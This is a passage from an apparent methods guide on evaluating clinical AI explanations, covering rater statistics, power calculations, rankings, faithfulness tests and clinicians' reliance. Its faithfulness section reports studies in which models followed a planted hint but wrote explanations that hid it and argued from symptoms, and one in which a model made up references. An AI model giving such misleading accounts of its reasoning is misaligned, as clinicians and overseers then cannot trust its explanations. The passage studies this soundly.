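Agreement statistics describe how reliable the scores are, but a comparison also needs enough scores. The hypothetical kidney clinic's three specialists fill in 240 forms about 40 patients, but these are not 240 independent pieces of evidence. A confusing patient record can lower six scores, and a strict specialist can lower 80. A specialist who likes configuration B's three-part layout may raise B's score for all 40 patients.

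An ordinary t-test ignores these connections. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often this leads to false positives. They had 60 people rate machine-written summaries of news articles, and estimated from the ratings how much people differ in strictness and in which system they prefer. They then simulated studies comparing equally good systems. A test at the usual 5% significance level should find a difference in only 5% of such studies. When the same three raters judged every summary of 100 articles, the test found a difference in about 40% of studies. With 60 raters, it still found one in about 8%.

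Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they resampled real ratings of chatbot safety in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one comparison was 0.019 when the analysis left out which rater gave each rating, and 0.045 when it included that information.

### A model with terms for cases and raters

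A mixed model handles this by giving cases and raters their own terms. For scores from 1 to 5, the ordinal version is

log-odds(score ≤ c) = μ_c − (β_configuration + u_case + v_rater)

where c runs from 1 to 4, and the log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| μ_c | Sets the boundary between a score of c and the next one up, so the steps on the scale need not be equal |
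| β_configuration | Raises or lowers a configuration's scores relative to a baseline configuration |
| u_case | Raises or lowers every score for one patient |
| v_rater | Raises or lowers every score from one clinician |

Because of the minus sign, a positive β makes low scores less likely. β is a fixed effect, with a separate estimate for each configuration, because the team wants to know about these particular configurations. The patient and clinician terms are random effects, which treat the patients and clinicians as samples from larger groups, because the result should hold for others too.

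If β for configuration B is 0.5, B's odds of a score of 4 or 5 are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times A's. If an average rater has a 60% probability of giving A a 4 or 5 for an average patient, the probability for B is 71%. For a strict rater with v = −1, the probabilities are 36% for A and 48% for B.

The v term accounts for a rater's strictness but not for a liking for B's layout, because it shifts the ratings of both configurations equally. Steen and Markert therefore also let the differences between systems vary by rater and by document, which statisticians call random slopes. Without random slopes, the model understates the uncertainty in β. But three raters are too few to estimate how much clinicians' preferences vary, so a better model cannot make up for a very small panel.

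To test whether an architecture's effect depends on the language model, the team replaces β_configuration with three terms:

β₁ × multi-agent + β₂ × thinking + β₃ × multi-agent × thinking

Each label equals 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The multi-agent design then changes the log-odds by β₁ for non-thinking models and by β₁ + β₃ for thinking models. If β₁ is 1 and β₃ is −2, the design helps non-thinking models and hurts thinking models by the same amount.

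Detecting an interaction such as β₃ takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an equally large average effect of the architecture. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so with the same total number of ratings, its standard error is twice that of the average effect. Gabrielli and colleagues had only 7 to 13 reviews for each combination of design and model, so they could detect only a very large interaction.

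### A Bayesian analysis from Kenya

Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) used a model of this family in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. Kenyan nurses had written short cases from their own work and asked for advice. Five language models and a group of mostly early-career doctors answered 507 of these cases. Six family physicians, working in pairs, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told the source.

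The team fitted a Bayesian ordinal model, which combines the data with a prior range of plausible values and gives a probability for each possible result. They used it to calculate the probability that an answer would score at least 4. This is easier to interpret than an average, because the form defines a score of 4 but not one of 3.7. The doctors' answers had an 11% probability of scoring at least 4 for leaving out nothing critical, while the language models' answers exceeded 90% on most qualities. Moving from 11% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 73.

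The statistical model has terms for the source of the answer, the quality being rated and the panel of physicians. It has no term for the case, so it loses some of the precision gained by having every source answer the same cases. It also has no term for a panel's preference for one source, which makes the results look too certain. Neither missing term threatens the main result, because the gap between the doctors and the language models is so large. On omissions, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the lowest-scoring language model averaged 4.16. The order among the five language models is much less certain, because their intervals already mostly overlapped and allowing for panels' preferences could widen them.

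The probabilities also depend directly on the team's decision to keep the lower score when two physicians' scores differed by one point. Agreement was often poor, with weighted kappas from −0.10 to 0.55, so this rule probably applied often. If two physicians each independently gave at least a 4 to 90% of answers, only 81% would get at least a 4 from both. Modelling both physicians' original scores would avoid the problem.

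No analysis can correct for differences between the tasks given to doctors and language models. Mwaniki and colleagues told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, while the doctors wrote their answers by hand as if advising a nurse. The doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, and the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015.

### How many ratings the knee study would need

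Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. To compare approval rates p₁ and p₂ with independent ratings, each configuration needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power. The approval rates that Ahadian and colleagues reported give these numbers:

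| Comparison | Approval rates | Ratings per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent and triggered debate | 0.78 and 0.88 | about 220 |
| Debate with altered trigger and triggered debate | 0.82 and 0.88 | about 550 |
| Single agent and specialist agents | 0.78 and 0.84 | about 670 |
| Specialist agents and triggered debate | 0.84 and 0.88 | about 1,180 |

The last comparison, which isolates the effect of the triggered debate, needs more than five times as many ratings as the first. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of ratings required.

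A five-point score gives more information than a yes-or-no approval rating. If we assume that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, about 250 ratings per configuration would be enough to detect the 0.2-point difference in quality between specialist agents and triggered debate. A team that cares mainly about approval can still plan its sample around the score if it accepts a less precise estimate of the approval rate.

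Rating both configurations on the same patients also reduces the number, because only patients whose two explanations get different verdicts help to separate them. Say that a clinician approves only the debate explanation for 7% of patients and only the other for 3%. The difference is still 4 points, but the required number of patients is now

n = 7.85 × (0.07 + 0.03 − 0.04²) / 0.04² ≈ 480

Pairing requires 480 patients with two ratings each, instead of 2,360 separate ratings. The size of this reduction depends on how often the two ratings for a patient match. If they matched no more often than expected by chance, pairing would not reduce the number of ratings needed.

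Clustering increases the number again. When several clinicians judge the same explanation, their verdicts are similar, so each extra verdict adds less than a new one would. The required total grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With three clinicians per explanation and a correlation of 0.4, the design effect is 1.8. This raises the required sample per configuration from the 220 ratings in the table to about 400, or about 130 explanations.

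Clusters formed by raters are larger and can reduce the effective sample size more. If three specialists share the 480 patients, each makes 160 paired comparisons. Even a correlation of 0.02 among one specialist's comparisons gives a design effect of 4.2, so the 480 patients provide only as much information as about 115 independent ones. That correlation means specialists' preferences for the debate typically vary by only about 4 percentage points.

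Adding patients cannot solve this, because however many there are, the three specialists' comparisons can provide no more information than 3/0.02 = 150 independent patients would. Twenty-two specialists with about 40 different patients each would be enough.

### More raters or more cases

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more reliable an average score becomes with extra raters:

reliability with k raters = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

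where r is the reliability of one rater, such as a single-rater ICC. Psychologists use it to predict how a personality or IQ test becomes more reliable with more questions, as *Power Contours* explains. A single-rater reliability of 0.5 becomes 0.67 with two raters, 0.75 with three, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten. The first two extra raters add 0.25, and the next seven add only 0.16.

These figures show how well a team can tell good explanations from bad ones. To compare configurations, it needs a precise average difference, which also depends on the number of patients. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give formulas for many such designs. If every rater scores both configurations for every patient, their formula amounts to

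variance of the average difference = R/p + S/q + E/(pq)

with p raters and q patients. R is how much raters vary in their preference for B over A, S is how much B's advantage varies between patients, and E is everything else. Adding patients does nothing to R/p, and adding raters does nothing to S/q. If either number is small and stays fixed, power can therefore level off well below 100%.

The table applies this to the kidney clinic, assuming R = 0.04, S = 0.25 and E = 0.64 (standard deviations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points).

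| Design | Completed forms | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 specialists, the same 40 patients | 240 | 0.158 |
| 3 specialists, the same 80 patients | 480 | 0.138 |
| 6 specialists, the same 40 patients | 480 | 0.125 |
| 3 specialists, the same 1,000 patients | 6,000 | 0.117 |
| 3 specialists, 40 different patients each | 240 | 0.144 |
| 12 specialists, 10 different patients each | 240 | 0.104 |

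A study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or somewhat more with very few raters. The clinic's original plan could therefore detect a difference of about 0.44 points. With the same number of forms, twelve specialists with ten patients each could detect a difference of 0.29 points.

For a fixed number of ratings, giving each rater different patients is usually a better way to compare systems than the common practice of collecting several ratings per text. Steen and Markert found this for summaries, and *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each.

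Some research seems to point the other way. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) recommends fewer items with more ratings each, and Pandita and colleagues also favour more raters per item. Much of the conflict comes from what these studies measure. Their simulations judge a model by how well its responses match people's responses to the same item, and some of their measures compare the whole spread of opinion, which one or two ratings cannot show. On a set of social media comments, Pandita and colleagues found that one rating per item was best for checking the majority answer and 20 for checking the spread. On their safety ratings, however, even the majority answer needed 40 ratings per item.

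*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also concludes that many human evaluations are too small and recommends more raters per item. Its simulations compared 3 raters per item with 10, which also increases the total number of ratings, so they do not show whether a fixed number of ratings should go to more items or more raters per item.

A configuration study should recruit as many clinicians as possible and give each a mostly separate set of patients. Every clinician should also rate a small shared set, perhaps ten patients, because a study with no overlap cannot measure agreement.

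### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

When clinicians choose between two explanations, the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into one scale. Each configuration has a strength s, and

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

For example, clinicians compare B with A 60 times and choose B 36 times, then compare C with B 60 times and choose C 40 times. Setting A's strength to 1 gives B a strength of 1.5 and C a strength of 3. The model predicts that C would beat A in 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of comparisons, although clinicians haven't compared C with A.

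The team should still collect some direct comparisons of A and C. If clinicians chose C in only 30 of 60 such comparisons, a single scale would not describe their preferences. They might prefer C to B because C is thorough, but like A's brevity when comparing A with C.

Analysts can add terms to the statistical model for other influences on raters' choices. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models on data analysis, includes a term for position, since people may favour the answer on one side of the screen. When *MedArena* added terms for style, its top-ranked language model fell to third place.

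A ranking can make small differences look large. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compared models on marketing tasks, the top model would beat the bottom one only about 61% of the time. *MedArena*'s highest rating was 1128 (95% interval 1093 to 1173), and GPT-4o's was 1103 (1074 to 1138). These intervals overlap so much that the order of the two models could easily be wrong. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing a few preferences can change which model ranks first.

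Pairwise choices are no more independent than scores. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, two physicians chose between treatment plans from two versions of a model that were trained differently. Overall they preferred one version in 66.2% of cases (p < 0.001), but one physician chose it 77.5% of the time and the other 54%. Recalculating the p-value with the two treated as a sample of physicians gives about 0.41. The data show that these two physicians, taken together, preferred that version, but they are very weak evidence of what a third would choose.

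### Testing many differences at once

The knee study's four rated configurations form six pairs. Comparing every pair on each of the form's four qualities would take 24 tests. If the configurations were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Scores for different qualities tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but it would still be far above 5%.

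Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. The team sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With six tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the first passes because it is below 0.05/6 ≈ 0.0083. The second fails because it is above 0.05/5 = 0.01, so the procedure stops and only the first difference counts as significant. Without the correction, the first three would have counted.

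In *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology*, three blinded reviewers ranked five AI systems' answers to 50 scenarios. The researchers first tested whether the systems differed at all, using one set of rankings per scenario instead of treating all 150 evaluations as independent. They then compared the systems in pairs with Holm's correction. The single set per scenario accounts for the repeated scenarios, but a preference shared by the three reviewers could still affect every result.

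Mwaniki and colleagues made no correction for multiple comparisons, arguing that a Bayesian model avoids repeated significance tests. This is only partly convincing. A Bayesian model can guard against chance findings if its priors pull the estimates towards one another, but theirs were broad. Six sources and 11 qualities allow 165 pairwise contrasts, and some would probably look real by chance even if all the sources were equal. This objection applies to the small gaps between language models, but not to the doctors' large deficits.

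The simplest way to limit false positives from multiple tests is to choose one main comparison in advance, such as triggered debate versus specialist agents on the overall score. That test needs no correction, and the team can report the others as exploratory.

### When no difference appears

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two configurations are equally good, because a small study would often get the same result even if one were clearly better. To support a claim of equality, researchers use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The configurations count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

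The kidney clinic might set an equivalence margin of 0.2 points. If B scores 0.05 higher and the standard error is 0.158, the interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.31, and the clinic could conclude neither that the two differ nor that they are equivalent. With a standard error of 0.08, the same difference would give an interval from −0.08 to 0.18, and the clinic could call the two equivalent.

Establishing equivalence can require a large sample. If both configurations have a true approval rate of 85% and the margin is 5 percentage points, 80% power requires about 870 independent ratings per configuration. The margin should be based on clinical judgement and set before ratings are collected, since a team that chose it afterwards could make it wide enough to call almost any two systems equivalent.

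The choice is often between a cheap design and an expensive one. For example, a hospital may accept a single agent if it is not much worse than a debate between agents that costs several times as much. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the cheaper design is worse by more than a set margin, and usually needs fewer ratings than an equivalence test.

### Fixing the plan before the ratings arrive

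Teams make many choices after they see their data, such as which quality to emphasise, which raters to exclude and whether to count a 3 as approval. Each choice may be reasonable, but choosing the analysis that gives the clearest result produces false findings even if every test is correct. Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting ratings. For a configuration study, the plan should state the main comparison, the rating form, the number of cases and raters, the statistical model, the margin for equivalence and the exact version of each language model.

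A public plan for the knee study would have shown whether the team always intended to report a single quality score.

The team also has to state in the plan when the study will stop. Clinicians return their forms over weeks, so a team could test the results as they come in and stop once p falls below 0.05. With five evenly spaced tests, this raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. A team that wants the option of stopping early can plan the tests in advance and use a stricter threshold at each.

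## Correct, faithful and well-rated explanations

Even a preregistered study with many raters measures only how clinicians respond to an explanation. A highly rated explanation may still contain a false statement, support a wrong answer, or give reasons that played no part in producing the answer.

### Four properties of one explanation

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* includes an exam question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart instead of two. Her mother had a history of lithium exposure and alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini correctly chose a low level of parathyroid hormone. The girl's abnormalities suggest DiGeorge syndrome, in which the glands that make this hormone are often underdeveloped.

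Researchers can check four properties of the model's response separately.

| Property | Question in the newborn's case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Is her parathyroid hormone low? | Blood test or answer key |
| Correct facts | Does she have a cleft palate? Does a missing piece of chromosome 22 cause DiGeorge syndrome? | Patient's record and medical references |
| Faithfulness | Did the findings that the model cites lead to its answer? | Change the findings and run the model again |
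| High ratings | Do clinicians find the explanation convincing? | Ask them |

A model could pick the right answer but attribute DiGeorge syndrome to chromosome 5, where a missing piece causes a different condition. It could also write only true sentences and still pick the wrong answer. For example, doctors associate lithium in pregnancy with a malformed tricuspid valve, which was another of the options, so an accurate paragraph about lithium could end in that answer.

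An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the system's answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Clinicians can judge plausibility from the text, but not faithfulness. Suppose one model works out the diagnosis from the newborn's heart and palate, another has memorised the exam question, and both write the same paragraph. A blinded rater has no basis for scoring them differently, but only the first model's paragraph is faithful.

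In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) use the term "expressed" reasoning for what raters score. They point out that tools such as R-IDEA, which educators designed for trainees, depend on the assumption that written reasoning meaningfully reflects how the writer thinks. That assumption is imperfect even for trainees, but a supervisor can at least watch a trainee examine the next patient. Asking a model for more reasons only produces more text, which may be no more faithful than the original.

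### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

The usual test is to change something in the input and see what happens to the answer and the explanation.

| | Explanation cites the input | Explanation does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | Consistent with faithfulness | Hidden influence |
| Answer stays the same | Decoration, or one of several sufficient reasons | No sign of influence |

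In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini listed five concepts. Its answer stayed the same when either the facial features or the mother's substance use was removed, but changed when any of the other three was, so it scored 3/5. Across six models and 150 questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

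Random variation probably accounts for some of that 23.3%. When the models answered each unchanged question ten times, they gave the same answer in about 88% of runs on average. If the removal test used similar settings, at least 12% of answers would have changed with nothing removed. In the newborn's case, GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer when the researchers only reworded the question. Two of the three concepts whose removal supposedly changed its answer were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". These are conclusions, not findings in the newborn, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

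Instability may also explain the study's most surprising result, that removing a cited concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). The researchers suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But models also tend to give inconsistent answers to questions they get wrong, so those answers would change more often whatever the researchers removed. Repeating the unchanged question just as many times would provide the missing baseline.

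Redundant evidence can instead make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. A paediatrician would probably still suspect DiGeorge syndrome if the newborn had no cleft palate, because the heart defect and small jaw also point to it. That doesn't mean the paediatrician ignored the palate. Researchers can partly address this by removing several findings together, or by measuring how far the model's probability for its answer falls rather than whether the answer changes.

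Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar removal test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 exam questions. Each reasoning step had to quote a passage from the question, and the team blanked out one quoted passage at a time. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer. The team reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and takes this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, so removals made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

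Their hint test gives clearer evidence. The team added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models then chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 percentage points. That drop is too large to be random variation, so the hint must have caused most of the changes. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, though the program that searched for these mentions may have missed subtle ones. An explanation that leaves out the hint and argues from the patient's symptoms misrepresents why the model chose the hinted answer. Following the hint is not itself unfaithful, since a model may reasonably assume that the user knows the answer.

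Five physicians also rated answers from the same models to 30 health questions from Reddit. Afolabi and colleagues call these ratings assessments of faithfulness, but the rating form covers logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and harm, all of which concern the text. The Reddit questions also contained no planted hints. The study therefore can't show whether physicians give unfaithful explanations high scores.

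In a configuration study, engineers can run such tests without taking up clinicians' time. For the knee system, they could raise a patient's pain score from 2 to 7, recalculate the discordance score and leave the imaging unchanged. An explanation that attributes the phenotype to low pain should then change. In a design with several agents, they can also delete the Physiologist's notes before the Lead Consultant reads them. If the conclusion stays the same in nearly every case, an explanation that presents it as the joint view of two specialists is misleading, even if clinicians like it.

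### High scores for wrong answers

*Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 and GPT-4o on questions that had produced wrong answers according to the official key. Four medical experts worked in two groups, and each group assessed 99 such questions. They saw the official answer and both models' answers with short explanations, but not the models' names. GPT-5 averaged 3.38 out of 5 for logical coherence, and GPT-4o averaged 2.93.

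GPT-5's average is above the midpoint of the scale, even though the answers were supposedly wrong. The experts also attributed about 60% of each model's errors to faulty reasoning. A coherent explanation can thus support a wrong answer, but the study cannot show how often, because some answers marked wrong were fine. In one case, the answer key gave "PFAPA syndrome", a recurrent fever disorder, and GPT-5 gave the more specific "Adult PFAPA syndrome". Other keys were out of date or forced an uncertain result into yes, no or maybe. Hou and colleagues also don't state whether both models missed every question. If GPT-5 got some of them right, that could explain part of its lead in coherence.

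High scores for wrong diagnoses can be counted in a study of children's rashes. *Comparative Expert Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models for Pediatric Rash Diagnosis* (Lahut, Erdede and Sezer Yamanel, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 15 real cases with photographs. Three paediatricians scored each response from 1 to 5 for usefulness and safety, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers separately checked whether the leading diagnosis was correct.

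The models named the right leading diagnosis in 34 of 45 responses (76%), and 82% of the paediatricians' ratings were 4 or 5. Lahut and colleagues warn that wrong answers could still receive high grades. They don't report ratings by correctness in the main article, but the published figures are enough to work out a minimum:

- Only 24 of the 135 ratings were below 4.
- All three models missed a case of porphyria, a disorder that can make skin blister in sunlight, and these responses account for nine of the low ratings.
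- Four other wrong responses, including one that took infectious mononucleosis for a drug reaction, had such low averages that all 12 of their ratings must have been below 4.
- At most three low ratings are left for the other four wrong responses, so at least nine of their 12 ratings were 4 or 5.

The paediatricians therefore marked seven of the wrong responses down heavily and gave the other four mostly good scores. The good scores weren't necessarily careless, because the team counted a response as wrong even if the right diagnosis came second on its list, and such a response could still contain safe, useful advice. But the scale defines a 4 as "generally correct and safe", and a hospital that saw only these scores would not know that the leading diagnosis was wrong.

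The paediatricians had helped care for these children and knew the diagnoses. Raters without that knowledge would probably have scored the incorrect responses higher.

### Perceived ability and benchmark accuracy

Models can also rank differently on ratings than on accuracy. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had six language models and a panel of physicians question a simulated patient, then propose a diagnosis and treatment. The study used nine cases, with nine analyses of each. A separate group of 37 physicians scored the analyses on seven qualities and ranked them, with reference answers on screen. The team combined the scores into a measure of perceived capability and compared it with each model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real cases.

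The physicians generally rated models with higher benchmark accuracy as more capable, but the gains were smaller among the most accurate models. The team's curve fits the data closely (R² = 0.97), but a flexible curve through six points nearly always will, so the evidence for diminishing returns is weak. The physicians also rated different cases from those in the benchmark. Diagnostic accuracy was one of the seven qualities they scored, so some of the agreement between the two measures is built in.

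The rankings are more informative about what physicians value. "Perceived clinical acceptability" had the strongest association with a high rank, followed by the logic of the questions put to the patient, and then by diagnostic accuracy. Acceptability is close to an overall impression, so its first place is unsurprising. The weight physicians gave to the questioning matters more, because an accuracy benchmark does not measure the quality of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed one rare neurological case that most of the models and physicians missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support its conclusion.

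In the Vivaldi study, the multi-agent design improved the thinking models' triage accuracy but lowered experts' ratings of their explanations.

### Planting errors in medical answers

A working grading method should lower an answer's score for a dangerous error. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks grade answers this way.

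The team started with answers from OpenAI's o3 and used another model to insert one error into each copy. The team used 13 types of error, and two models had to agree that a type suited the answer. A program confirmed that the rest of the text was unchanged, and an LLM judge checked that the error was present and could affect care. In an answer about a child's ear infection, for example, the edit replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin, which in children can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness.

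Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) looked at 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The judge then graded the original and altered answers separately. On HealthBench, the original scored higher in 31.1% of 1,921 pairs, the scores were equal in 57.7%, and the altered answer scored higher in 11.2%. An added error should not improve an answer, so most of that 11.2% is probably random variation in grading. If random variation puts the original ahead equally often, the error itself lowered the rubric score in only about 20% of pairs (31.1 − 11.2).

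| Planted error | Reviews judging that it could change care | Chance that the original scores higher (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a patient to wait who needs care | 100% | 0.85 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 0.77 |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 0.76 |
| Missing step | 94% | 0.62 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 0.54 |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 100% | 0.52 |
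| Invented evidence | 50% | 0.52 |

A value of 0.5 means the rubric is no better than chance. Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold considered it important, yet the rubrics almost never detected such errors. Rubric writers can foresee that an answer about chest pain should recommend urgent care, but they can't write a criterion for every dose a model might get wrong. Results on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of eleven, were close to chance.

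Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim against web searches. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this method flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors. A team would still have to review a great many flags.

These results concern rubrics and LLM judges, and clinicians reading the same answers might do better. The twelve reviewers could judge how serious an error was, but the study did not test whether they would have found it, because they saw both versions side by side with the change highlighted. A paediatrician would almost certainly notice aspirin in advice about a child, but a clinician could much more easily miss a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80, especially after reading dozens of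 explanations.

### Designs that keep the properties apart

The simplest remedy is to record correctness separately, as Lahut and colleagues did. Someone other than the raters compares each answer with the reference and checks every fact against the patient's record. Physicians are unlikely to make these checks unprompted. In the study of AI answers at an Israeli hospital, physicians were no less satisfied with a model that made up most of its references.

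Separate scores also prevent good style from compensating for a dangerous mistake. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of any explanation with a serious safety error, however complete it is. They cite a study of five difficult scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the minor criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones. An unweighted average would not have shown this difference.

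Teams must also decide whether raters see the reference answer. Raters who see it find more errors, but they may also judge the reasoning by whether it reaches the right conclusion. A doctor using the system before the diagnosis is known is in the same position as a rater who hasn't seen the answer. A team can do both by having raters score the explanation, then see the reference answer and score it again, with the first score locked. In the newborn's case, the score for a persuasive argument for the malformed valve might fall from 4 to 2. The average fall in score on wrong answers measures how misleading a configuration's explanations are, and it could differ a lot between two configurations with the same accuracy.

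Planted errors test whether raters notice mistakes. The hypothetical kidney clinic could add some extra explanations, each with one altered fact, such as a dose or a creatinine value, and mix them in with the rest. It should use equal numbers from each configuration and leave their scores out of the averages. If specialists notice only half of the planted errors, a high accuracy score from them is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate. The clinic needs a fair number of planted errors, because a specialist who catches nine out of ten could have a true detection rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. It should also count how often specialists report errors in unaltered text, since a rater who objects to everything would catch every planted error.

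Researchers can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer by comparing configurations on cases where both gave the same answer. Suppose the clinic's configurations agree on the cause of kidney decline for 30 of 40 patients. Configuration B's ratings average 0.1 points higher for those patients and 0.9 points higher for the other ten, or 0.3 points higher overall. Three-quarters of that overall lead comes from the patients for whom the answers differed, so B may mainly be giving better answers rather than better explanations.

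This comparison can include cases where both configurations gave the same wrong answer, which the comparison with MedGuideX left out. But patients on whom two configurations agree are probably easier than average, so the result may not apply to the hard ones.

Giving both configurations the reference answer to explain would make every case usable. However, the explanations could not be faithful to how the system normally works, because each configuration would be justifying an answer it did not produce.

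### When no single answer is correct

All of this assumes that there is a correct answer to separate from the explanation, and often there isn't one. Jiang and colleagues note that there is often more than one defensible plan for managing a patient. For a patient with a badly damaged knee and little pain, one rheumatologist might start with exercise and weight loss, and another might first ask whether painkillers are hiding the pain. No test can show that "structure-dominant" is the right label, because the label is an interpretation. A study that counted only agreement with an answer key would penalise a sensible plan that the key's author didn't think of. In such cases, expert judgement is the best measure available.

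Medical educators use the Script Concordance Test to score such questions without a single right answer. The test-taker reads a case and a possible diagnosis, learns a new finding, and rates from −2 to +2 how much it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. The score depends on how that rating compares with an expert panel's. Jiang and colleagues describe a study that gave ten models 750 such items. The models chose the extremes too often and the neutral option too rarely, which suggests that they treat weak evidence as decisive. A confident, well-written explanation could easily hide this fault from someone who reads only that explanation.

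The argument from uncertainty has limits, because even a debatable interpretation rests on factual claims that can be wrong. Two rheumatologists may disagree about the plan for the knee, but neither would accept an explanation that gives the wrong pain score or omits the naproxen on the drug list.

How much faithfulness matters depends on how the doctor uses the explanation. A doctor who checks every step against the record can use a sound argument even if the model reached its answer another way. Faithfulness matters more when the doctor uses the explanation to decide whether to trust an answer that is hard to check. If the explanation attributes the answer to a newborn's heart defect, the doctor will expect the model to detect the same defect in the next baby, but that expectation is justified only if the model did rely on the defect.

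## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

Unlike a rater, a doctor who reads an explanation has to decide whether to act on it, usually without knowing whether the system's answer is right. A convincing explanation helps the doctor when the answer is right but does harm when it is wrong, so researchers need to measure doctors' decisions as well as raters' scores.

### Appropriate reliance

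Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

To measure reliance, researchers often ask clinicians for a decision, show them the advice and ask again. The most informative cases are those that only the clinician or only the system got right at first. Adoption is how often a clinician who was wrong switches to the system's correct answer. Resistance is how often a clinician who was right keeps that answer when the system is wrong. If nothing changes in the other cases,

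change in accuracy = adoption × S − (1 − resistance) × C

where S is the share of cases that only the system got right, and C is the share that only the clinician got right.

Suppose the specialists at the hypothetical kidney clinic diagnose 70% of patients correctly on their own. With a plain explanation, adoption is 60% and resistance is 70%. A more persuasive one raises adoption to 80% but lowers resistance to 40%.

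| System's accuracy | S | C | Change with plain explanation | Change with persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 12% | +9.6 points | +10.4 points |
| 60% | 12% | 22% | +0.6 points | −3.6 points |

With the more accurate system, the persuasive explanation produces slightly more correct diagnoses overall, but it also doubles the number of patients who lose a correct diagnosis, from 3.6 to 7.2 in every 100. With the less accurate system, the specialists would do better without AI than with the persuasive explanation.

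Something similar may happen with real physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), adoption was 64.3% and resistance was 64.6%. When the model's answer came with a supporting citation, adoption was higher (77%, compared with 34% without one) and resistance was lower (35%, compared with 92%). Answers with citations may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not fully explain these gaps.

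### Three formats for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects decisions. The participants were 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

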